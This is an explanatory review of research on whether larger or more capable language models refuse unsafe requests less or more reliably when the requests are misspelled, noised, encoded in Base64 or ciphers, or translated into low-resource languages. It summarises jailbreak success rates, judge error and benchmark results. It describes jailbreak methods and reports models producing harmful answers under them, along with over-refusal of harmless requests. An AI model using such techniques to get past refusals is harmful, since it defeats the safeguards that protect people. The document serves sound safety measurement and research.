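# How Model Size and Capability Affect Refusal of Misspelled, Noisy and Encoded Unsafe Requests

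## Surface changes, refusals and the measures used

Developers train large language models to refuse plainly dangerous or illegal requests, and the models usually do. But a model that refuses a request in ordinary spelling may answer it when someone misspells it, scatters capital letters through it or rewrites it in a cipher. These changes are called surface perturbations because they alter the form of a request but leave its meaning recoverable. Researchers disagree about whether larger, more capable and newer models are more or less sensitive to them.

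Greater capability could make a model either more or less likely to refuse an altered unsafe request. A stronger model copes better with damaged text, so it should recognize a misspelled dangerous request and refuse as usual. But it can also read ciphers that a weaker model cannot, so it can answer encoded requests that would have confused the weaker model. Both effects were reported early, in the same pair of models. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with 78 known jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a refusal, most often through role-play), which GPT-4 resisted much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The survey also describes an encoded request that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand but GPT-4 decoded and answered.

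### How models learn to refuse

Before any safety training, a language model has only learned to continue text, from a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of refusal training, developers pair unsafe requests with refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary requests and helpful answers, and adjust the model's parameters to make the paired responses more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with about 5 percent refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. The experiments in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) included a small-scale version of this training, with 80 unsafe requests and 80 harmless ones.

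Commercial developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI uses both stages. They also describe a weakness of refusal training, which is that it teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, and the sorting depends heavily on phrasing. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework material, then refused when the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

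For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which multiplies a score for the answer's safety by a score for its helpfulness. A general answer without operational detail can therefore receive a good reward, whereas the older scheme recognized only full compliance or refusal. Evaluators can no longer tell much about harm from the absence of a refusal, so they have to examine the answer.

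Training method makes a large difference even when model size stays the same. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways and tested it on 420 unsafe prompts, some plain and others with role-play, missing vowels or a simple cipher. The base model gave harmful answers to 65.5 percent of them. That fell to 34.3 percent with plain fine-tuning, 6.7 percent with fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and 1.2 percent with preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. However, a model that refuses nearly everything will look robust on a test made up only of unsafe requests. On a set of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, the base model refused 6 percent and the trained versions refused between 34 and 60 percent.

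### Test requests, judges and attack success rate

Researchers need a fixed set of unsafe requests to compare refusals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of 510 descriptions of harmful behavior, 400 of them text only, on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. The researchers wrote them guided by the usage policies of four AI companies, and removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. HarmBench is old for the field but still in use, and the 80 unsafe requests in *Before Retrieval Begins* came from it.

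A judge then decides which answers are harmful. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of unsafe requests in the set that get an answer the judge considers harmful, so 30 harmful answers to 400 requests give an ASR of 7.5 percent. "Success" refers to the person trying to get around the refusal, so a lower ASR is safer.

The judge's standard matters a lot when models differ in ability. HarmBench's main judge is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that it agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does. It counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the result is faulty, such as malicious code that does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safety training from its competence.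 For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they used a stricter test that checks whether the protected text appears, and ASR rose in the largest models. They guess that the smaller models could not reproduce the text. Similarly, a judge that requires a correct answer will tend to make weak models look safe.

Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected result is then

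ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more harmful than the other. If both models answer harmfully half the time and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each, it can still report an average ASR of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. This happens when the judge misses more harmful answers from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second.

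ASR@N is the share of unsafe requests that draw at least one harmful answer in N attempts. Best-of-N sampling makes a new random alteration to the request for each attempt and produces a curve of ASR@N as N grows. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, p is 0.01 and N is 392, which gives a 98 percent chance.

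### Noise and encoding

Noise is light, random change to text that a person can still read, such as typos, altered capitalization or shuffled letters. The question "What time does the library open?" might become "Waht tmie deos the lIbrary oPen?" Encoding rewrites the text systematically, and the reader must undo this before the request makes sense. If every letter moves one place along the alphabet, the same question becomes "Xibu ujnf epft uif mjcsbsz pqfo?"

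Light noise leaves most words recognizable, so even a fairly weak model can usually understand the question, and the test is whether it still refuses. An encoded request first tests whether the model can decode the text, and it tests refusal only if the model can.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared AI benchmarks, makes a similar distinction. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) separates perturbations that preserve a request's meaning from manipulations of its encoding or formatting. The perturbation category includes paraphrases and synonyms as well as character-level edits, and the encoding category includes invisible characters and structured wrappers. Results for these categories therefore reflect more than the effects of typos and ciphers.

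### Size, capability and generation

A model's size, capability and generation are easy to confuse. Size is the number of parameters, the values learned during training. Capability is the model's score on general benchmarks, and generation is its release date within a model line. The three often rise together, but a small recent model can outscore a large old one, and each could affect refusals differently.

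Comparisons of commercial models usually mix all three, along with differences in safety training. The early comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had this problem. Shayegani and colleagues thought it unclear whether GPT-4 did better because its safety training had included those known prompts or because of some more basic improvement. Yuan and colleagues, at OpenAI, had the same problem because their two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in architecture, training data and overall capability, so they also trained a second pair that differed only in safety training. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed commercial model, but they can compare several sizes of one open-weight family (models whose parameters anyone can download). This comes closer to isolating size, provided that the developer trained every size in the same way.

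### Sensitivity and safety

A model's sensitivity is the change from its own baseline, meaning its behavior on the same requests in unaltered form. Refusal consistency is the same idea turned round: the less the refusal rate changes, the more consistent the model. MLCommons has made a formal measure of this, the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack.

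An invented example shows why a model's sensitivity to altered requests should be read alongside its baseline rate of harmful answers. Suppose model A answers 1 percent of plain unsafe requests harmfully and 6 percent of altered ones, while model B's rate rises from 10 percent to 12. B is less sensitive, since its rate rises by 2 points and A's by 5, but A is safer to deploy because it gives half as many harmful answers to altered requests. The comparison can also depend on whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio. If model C's rate rose from 10 percent to 16, its increase would be larger than A's in points, but its rate would have grown by a factor of 1.6 and A's by a factor of 6.

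*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, tested eight open-weight models on 264 unsafe prompts in eleven hazard categories. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent the prompts first unaltered and then transformed by known jailbreak techniques, eleven of which entered the results. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent, an average gap of 7.57 points. For violent crimes, it rose from 1.56 percent to 16.67 percent. For sexual content, where the models did worst at baseline, it fell from 20.31 percent to 17.67 percent. Maple and colleagues point out that the requests refused most often at baseline have the most room for refusals to fall. The same should hold for models, so one that starts out very safe has more room for a large gap.

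Most of the rise came from techniques other than surface perturbation. Role-play and template prompts drew unsafe responses 35.7 percent of the time, and structured wrappers 32.8 percent. The rates for the encoding category and both perturbation categories were between 12.0 and 14.9 percent, not far above the overall baseline. However, these figures are averages over eight quite different models, and Maple and colleagues suspect that some encoded prompts failed because the model could not decode them, an outcome the benchmark scores as safe.

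The benchmark gives at most weak evidence that larger models have smaller gaps. The three models with no more than 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of those five had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than at baseline. In an earlier version of the benchmark, by contrast, MLCommons found that all 39 models scored worse under attack than on their ordinary safety ratings. The smaller models include Qwen 2.5 7B, which dates from 2024, while the larger ones include much newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the difference in gaps could be due to model generation rather than size. Qwen 2.5 7B had also helped to generate one of the attacks and to select the attack configurations, which may have inflated its gap. Maple and colleagues call the size result preliminary.

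The judge's errors add more uncertainty. On responses that people had labeled, it misclassified 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. The second figure cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because every measured unsafe rate would then be at least 37.9 percent, and some are lower. The labeled sample presumably held harder cases than the average response. Altered prompts also tend to draw answers that are harder to judge than plain prompts do, so the judge's error may differ between the two, in which case subtracting one unsafe rate from the other does not remove it.

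### Three views

Researchers hold three views on how surface changes affect refusals as models improve. The first is that scale helps, because larger models recognize unsafe requests despite the changes and refuse them more consistently. The second is that scale creates new ways to bypass refusals, because more capable models can understand and answer requests in forms that their refusal training did not cover. The third is that training matters more than size, so refusal behavior can vary widely among models of the same size and be similar in models of very different sizes.

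## The case that larger models refuse more consistently

The view that scale helps assumes that refusal depends on the meaning a model recovers, not on the exact spelling. If so, a model should refuse in noisy text whatever it learned to refuse in clean text. Larger models should do so more reliably, because a small model is more likely to understand enough of a request to answer it but miss the signs that it is dangerous.

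There is good evidence that larger models read damaged text better, but much less that they refuse more consistently as a result. Most of the evidence on refusal comes from experiments that did not use typos.

### Reading damaged text

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open-weight models on text with realistic typos in 12 languages. A program created the typos by imitating typists' mistakes, such as hitting a neighboring key or dropping a letter. The models came in three sizes from each of the Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. They did ordinary tasks such as reading comprehension, mathematics and translation.

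With about one typo for every ten words, the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) lost 9.9 percent of its average score, the 4-billion model lost 5.7 percent and the 12-billion model lost 3.7 percent. OLMo's loss also fell with size, from 9.5 percent at 1 billion parameters to 4.3 percent at 13 billion. Qwen did not follow this pattern, as its three sizes lost 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 percent.

These losses are relative to each model's own score on clean text, which is probably fairer than comparing points, because a model can lose only the answers it would otherwise get right. In points, though, the advantage of size looks much smaller, and for Qwen it reverses. The smallest Gemma model lost about 2.4 points from a score near 24, and the largest lost about 2.3 points from a score near 61.

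The study contains no unsafe requests, so it measures reading and problem-solving under noise, not refusal. It also found that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, raised models' scores, but typos often lowered the tuned models' scores as much as those of the untuned versions, or more. Developers also teach refusal at this stage. If the training does not make ordinary skills more robust to typos, it may not make refusals more robust either.

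Larger models have a clearer advantage when text is more severely damaged. Language models normally read text in tokens, chunks that are often whole words. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) fed models math word problems one character at a time, so that no word chunks remained. Accuracy fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model. When the researchers scattered meaningless characters through the problems, larger models again did better than smaller ones in the same family.

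Zhuo and colleagues also found that some models often restated the problem in clean text before solving it, writing whole words or parts of words rather than copying one character at a time. Activity inside the network stayed fairly similar for noisy and clean text. The researchers therefore hypothesize that a model recovers the meaning while it reads, before it writes anything. The argument that larger models refuse more consistently depends on this mechanism. If a noisy unsafe request puts a model in nearly the same internal state as a clean one, the model should refuse both.

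Typo robustness depends on more than size. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B.

A model could also understand a noisy request and still answer it. Models learn to read from an enormous amount of text, including plenty of typos, but they learn to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that changing a few characters splits familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, so the request keeps its meaning but no longer resembles the examples used in safety training. If this is right, a model that reads noisy text better will refuse more consistently only if its refusals also generalize to that text.

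### Contests between attacker and target models

The strongest evidence that capable models are harder to talk out of a refusal comes from experiments in which one model attacks another. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target model. The attacker had up to 25 attempts to get the target to carry out each of 50 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. The four attack methods relied on repeated rewriting, persuasion, or leading up to the request over several turns of conversation.

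The researchers attacked 29 target models, ranging in ability from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3. Safety-trained models usually refuse to take part in such attacks, so the researchers first removed the refusals of the 22 attacker models. They gave every target the same standing safety instructions, taken from Llama 2, and scored the answers with HarmBench's judge.

They defined a target's vulnerability as the highest ASR that any attacker achieved against it by any method, and they measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Vulnerability fell as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose. Excluding four early Llama models, the fitted curve accounted for 83 percent of the variation in vulnerability between targets (R² = 0.83). The decline was gradual among targets weaker than the best attacker, which scored about 62 percent on MMLU-Pro,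 and steep among stronger targets.

This pattern led Panfilov and colleagues to model ASR as a function of the gap in capability between attacker and target. They first converted each score and each ASR to a logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The gap and the fitted relationship are then

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

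logit(ASR) = k·δ + c.

This straight line becomes an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when converted back to percentages, flattening near 0 and 100 percent. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and c = −0.79. With those values, an attacker that scores 62 percent on MMLU-Pro would have an ASR of about 68 percent against a target that scores 40 percent, 31 percent against a target with the same score as the attacker, and 9 percent against a target that scores 80 percent.

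When the researchers fitted the curve only to Qwen2.5 targets, it also closely predicted the ASRs for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which outscored every attacker. Assuming today's attack methods remain representative, the researchers forecast that human testers will have less and less success as models improve. A stronger method shifts the curve, so attackers can succeed against more capable targets.

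The four excluded models, Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 8B, were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Llama 2 sometimes refuses even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had training against attacks. Later Llama models follow the general trend. Excluding the four makes sense for describing recent models, but the resulting R² of 0.83 overstates how well capability alone predicts vulnerability across all 29 targets.

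Safety training could explain part of the main trend too, because more capable models tend to be newer and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure the computing power spent on safety training, but developers rarely disclose it.

The main objection to applying this evidence to typos is that the attackers reworded requests instead of misspelling them. Rewording tests the attacker's ability to disguise a request's purpose against the target's ability to recognize it. Random typos involve no attacker whose ability could be compared with the target's. The capability gap is therefore undefined for noise, and neither the sigmoid nor its ASR figures apply.

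The lower vulnerability of more capable targets may partly extend to misspelled requests. Those targets refused harmful requests in many wordings that their safety training probably didn't cover. A misspelled request also hides its purpose less than a clever rewording does, so it should be easier for a strong model to refuse. These results support the idea that capable models base refusals on meaning. But the attackers mostly wrote fluent text, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether broken-up words weaken a refusal, and it can't show how much capability helps against typos.

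### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a way to use their capability to refuse unsafe requests. A model can restate a garbled request in plain words, recognize what the user wants, compare that with the rules from its safety training and then decide whether to refuse. Restating helps on harmless tasks. In experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, telling a Qwen3 reasoning model to remove the noise from math problems before solving them raised its accuracy from 57.5 to 72.8 percent.

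*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. The researchers varied inference-time compute, the amount of computation a model uses while answering, in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks.

They started from the view that larger models had gained little robustness from their size. They cite a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues, which found larger models modestly but not reliably more robust, and another by Ren and colleagues, which they read as showing that robustness to jailbreaks falls as pretraining compute rises. Panfilov and colleagues cite the Ren study as showing the opposite, that more capable models resist human-like jailbreaks better. Both readings could be correct if the trend depends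 on the kind of attack.

More reasoning helped against known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 of them with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers to each request. Robustness rose almost steadily with inference-time compute. They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with the three middle levels all near 16. When they replayed successful prompts at the other levels, 36 percent worked at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest.

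Reasoning made little difference when an attacker could exploit unclear rules. In one test, an automated attacker that could rephrase misuse requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often found a harmless-sounding version whose answer did not clearly violate any policy, although the judge still counted the answer as harmful. Typos do not create this ambiguity, because a plainly dangerous request is still plainly dangerous once the model has read past the misspellings. Reasoning should therefore help with misspelled requests, although Zaremba and colleagues did not test them.

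They also say that longer reasoning only helps a model apply refusal rules to unfamiliar cases. The rules must already exist, the model must know them, and it must be able to tell instructions apart from other text in its input. Even then, reasoning can fail. One type of prompt got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted much better. At every reasoning level but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases.

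These experiments varied only the amount of reasoning and kept each model's parameter count fixed, so they show that one kind of capability can strengthen refusal, but not that size does. In later work, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open-weight reasoning models also became more robust with more reasoning, but became less robust when attackers could access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helped most in models that were already robust, and that model scale did not explain the results.

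*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters under many kinds of attack. The three safest, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, were all reasoning models, and the study attributes their safety to reasoning and self-reflection. Two of the three came from OpenAI, so that company's safety training is another possible explanation. GPT-OSS-20B was safer than models more than ten times its size, so reasoning supports the scale view only to the extent that larger models reason more, or better, about what to refuse.

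### Refusals under typos at different sizes

Few studies measure refusal itself under typos at several sizes of one model family. Two such studies are from 2024, and there appear to be none for the families released in 2025 and 2026.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests with 20 altered versions of each, one of them misspelled. Llama 3 8B fulfilled 22 percent of the plain requests and 30 percent of the misspelled ones, an increase of about 35 requests. Llama 3 70B went from 35 percent to 36, an increase of about four requests, which could easily be chance. The larger model was therefore more consistent, as the scale view predicts, but it was less safe, since it fulfilled more requests in either form.

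Two commercial models in the same test showed the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 16 percent of requests with or without misspellings, while misspellings raised GPT-4o's rate from 30 to 35 percent. Like other models from different generations, these two differ in much more than size.

Vega and colleagues ran a larger test of random noise, with 450 requests from SORRY-Bench and 25 randomly altered versions of each. Four of their model families came in more than one size. The models always chose the most probable next token, so any variation in their answers to a request came from the noise. To limit the effect of judge errors, the researchers sometimes counted an attack as successful only if more than one of the 25 answers was judged harmful. The table shows their average results across character replacement, insertion and deletion.

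| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests (%) | Success with 25 altered versions (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | 28.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.0 | 24.6 | 10.6 |
| Phi 3 Mini | 20.2 | 46.4 | 26.2 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | 36.9 | 20.2 |
| Phi 3 Medium | 29.1 | 53.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 48.0 | 77.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 34.2 | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | 65.8 | 19.1 |
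| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 59.9 | 18.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32.0 | 52.2 | 20.2 |

Six of these models are larger than the smallest member of their family. All but Phi 3 Medium had a lower success rate on altered requests than that smallest model, and all but Vicuna 13B had a smaller rise from their own baseline. This is the best direct support for the scale view, and it covers both safety and sensitivity.

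But the advantage did not keep growing with size. In both families with three sizes, the middle model was the safest on both plain and altered requests. Qwen 2 7B had the smallest rise in its family, but it started from a much higher baseline than the 1.5B model and ended 11 points above it. Vega and colleagues conclude that size alone is not enough, and suspect that differences in safety training data explain the pattern.

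The table also compares one attempt at a plain request with 25 attempts at altered ones, so some of the rise may come from the extra attempts rather than the typos. When the researchers let the models choose their words with some randomness, 25 attempts at the plain request usually worked at least as well as 25 altered ones.

GPT-4o, the only closed model tested, had the smallest rise, about 6 points from a baseline of 34.9 percent. This fits the idea that capable models are steadier, but Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model, had a rise of only 7 points from a much lower baseline of 14.0 percent.

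*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares smaller and larger models from the same developers, although it does not test typos. It tests 370 unsafe requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Translation into Chinese raised the share of harmful answers from 7.6 to 13.5 percent in GPT-4o-mini, but only from 5.4 to 6.2 percent in the larger GPT-4o.

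Google's models did not show the same advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9 percent of the original requests harmfully, almost the same as the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the other four forms raised its rate. But it answered 27.8 percent of the requests harmfully in at least one form, because different requests succeeded in different forms. The gap between those two rates was the widest among the five models tested. A steady average can hide many requests that a model refuses in one form and answers in another, and Llama 3 70B's one-point change under misspelling could hide similar differences.

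## The case that more capable models are exposed to more kinds of encoding

A model may understand an unsafe request and still not refuse it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation, which it calls mismatched generalization. Pretraining text includes many languages, computer code and common encodings, but safety training covers far fewer forms. A model can therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

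Wei and colleagues distinguish mismatched generalization from competing objectives, where a prompt puts a model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its safety training. Role-play prompts mostly work this way. They argue that scaling up solves neither problem and could make mismatched generalization worse, because larger models can read more kinds of text.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. English text in Base64 looks like gibberish to a person. They took 32 unsafe requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, sent them to three models in plain and encoded form, and sorted the answers by hand. They marked an answer as unclear if the model did not understand the request or answered off topic.

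| Model and form of request | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3 | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4, plain | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3, plain | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38 | 56 | 6 |

When requests were written in plain English, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each gave one harmful answer. When requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave only one. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless request in Base64, so its low rate came from being unable to follow the encoding, not from good safety training.

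But GPT-4 refused 21 of the 32 encoded requests. Either its safety training partly carried over to Base64, or it refused some requests because of their strange format. Wei and colleagues think the safety training probably contained no Base64 text, but they could not inspect it, and they call the evidence for their explanation indirect. The sample is also small.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more vulnerable than GPT-4 to other prompts. With the role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 75 percent of requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 97 percent. When Wei and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of their many techniques worked, all three models answered every request. The experiment shows that a stronger model can have weaknesses that a weaker one lacks, but not that it is less safe overall.

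These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, before GPT-5, could already decode a very similar cipher almost perfectly.

### A threshold for each encoding

For any one encoding, the ASR is the product of two shares:

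ASR = (share of requests the model can read) · (share of those it answers harmfully).

A model that cannot read an encoding has an ASR near zero, however weak its safety training. Once a model can read it, the ASR depends on whether refusal training covers that form of text. The ASR may therefore be low in weak models, high in models that can read the encoding but have not learned to refuse requests written in it, and low again in models that have learned both. Some encodings require a more capable model than others. Even models that can read an encoding may give poor answers to requests written in it, though this loss of quality tends to shrink as models improve.

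In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode text in nine ciphers and scored how closely the results matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. On the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99, GPT-4o 0.96, GPT-4o-mini 0.66, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. Gemini 1.5 Pro was stronger than GPT-4o-mini on most general benchmarks, so overall capability does not fully determine which ciphers a model can read.

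All five models did very poorly on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare in training data and makes a text about eight times as long in tokens. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only ciphers that are common in their training data. If that were still true, a developer could guard against most of the danger by covering a short list of encodings.

Many small open-weight models cannot decode even common encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that no model in its experiments could decode ROT13, and that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B could decode Base64, and 20.9 percent of the 14B model's answers to 150 harmful requests and 17.8 percent of the 32B model's scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The larger model was no more exposed, as one would expect if both could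 already decode Base64 well enough to understand the requests.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports much lower rates for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to between 0 and 1.5 percent of requests in Base64 and to none in ROT13. All five gave harmful answers more often, at rates from 0.5 to 9 percent, when requests had their vowels removed, which requires no decoding. This fits the threshold explanation, since even a small model can usually read text without vowels. However, Qwen2.5 14B has a rate of 1.5 percent in this study and 20.9 percent in the other. The studies scored answers differently, and 0.3 is a low cutoff for counting an answer as harmful, so their rates are not comparable.

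High refusal rates can be misleading too. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced letters in harmful and harmless requests with look-alike characters, then sent the requests to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B no longer distinguished between the two kinds of request and refused 99 percent of both. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 percent of the harmful requests but only 30 percent of the harmless ones.

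Llama refused only 10 percent of the harmless requests in plain text, but 83 percent when the researchers kept the instructions announcing an encoding and left the request itself unaltered. Most of Llama's extra refusals were therefore a reaction to the format. Such refusals are safe in a narrow sense, but they do not show that the model can recognize danger in encoded text.

Models that are better at decoding may also be more cautious. Maskey and colleagues measured how often models exactly decoded harmless text and harmful instructions, averaged over four ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best decoder, was exact on 71 percent of the harmless text but only 46 percent of the harmful instructions, while GPT-4o dropped only from 48 to 42 percent. This is some evidence that models' ability to refuse encoded requests doesn't always lag behind their ability to read them. But the models only had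 to decode the harmful instructions, not carry them out, and Maskey and colleagues regard many of these refusals as excessive.

### Low-resource languages

The same argument applies to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A model may learn enough of such a language to answer questions in it, while its refusal training is mostly in English and a few other major languages.

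Models are quickly getting better at low-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that average translation scores for these languages rose from 0.33 in the earliest models it tested to 0.51 in later ones, with the best recent models at about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. But models still differ widely on some languages. On a group of African and South American languages in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7. Some current models are therefore above the threshold for the least-covered languages while others are below it.

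*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives some of the most direct support for mismatched generalization. Models refused fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages but still answered harmless ones, so they had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions. The researchers could still tell from the network's internal activity whether a request was harmful, even where the model rarely refused. This is a problem for the view that scale helps, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

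Refusal carries over between many languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that the internal pattern associated with refusal was similar across all but one of the 14 languages they tested. The exception was Yoruba, and it is unclear whether other low-resource languages behave like it.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has the best recent comparison of models. It repeated MultiJail, an earlier test in which models gave many more unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. The repeat test covered 13 models, most from 2025 and 2026. They gave unsafe answers 24.5 percent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2 percent of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

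For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two rates were less than half a point apart. The low-resource rate was higher by 2.8 points in Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 in Mistral Large 3, 9.4 in EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and 17.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. The study's significance tests look unreliable, because a 1.5-point difference in one model was reported as significant and Llama's 17.4-point difference was not. Still, the largest gap was in one of the weakest models and most of the strongest had almost none, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if exposure simply grew with capability. Size doesn't fully explain the gaps either, because Mistral Large 3 is both large and recent and still had a gap of 8.8 points.

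Each of the three low-resource languages in that test has tens of millions of speakers, so the result may not hold for languages with much less text. Safety is also harder to measure in those languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, warns that a badly written answer can look like a refusal, so tests that ignore language quality may overestimate safety. Some of that apparent safety could disappear as models become more fluent.

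### Whether refusal training keeps up

The argument that exposure grows with capability also assumes that refusal training extends to new forms of text more slowly than reading ability does. Scale does not guarantee this, because a developer who knows about an encoding can include it in refusal training. The small gaps in safety between languages in several frontier models show that safety can catch up, though outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from deliberate training.

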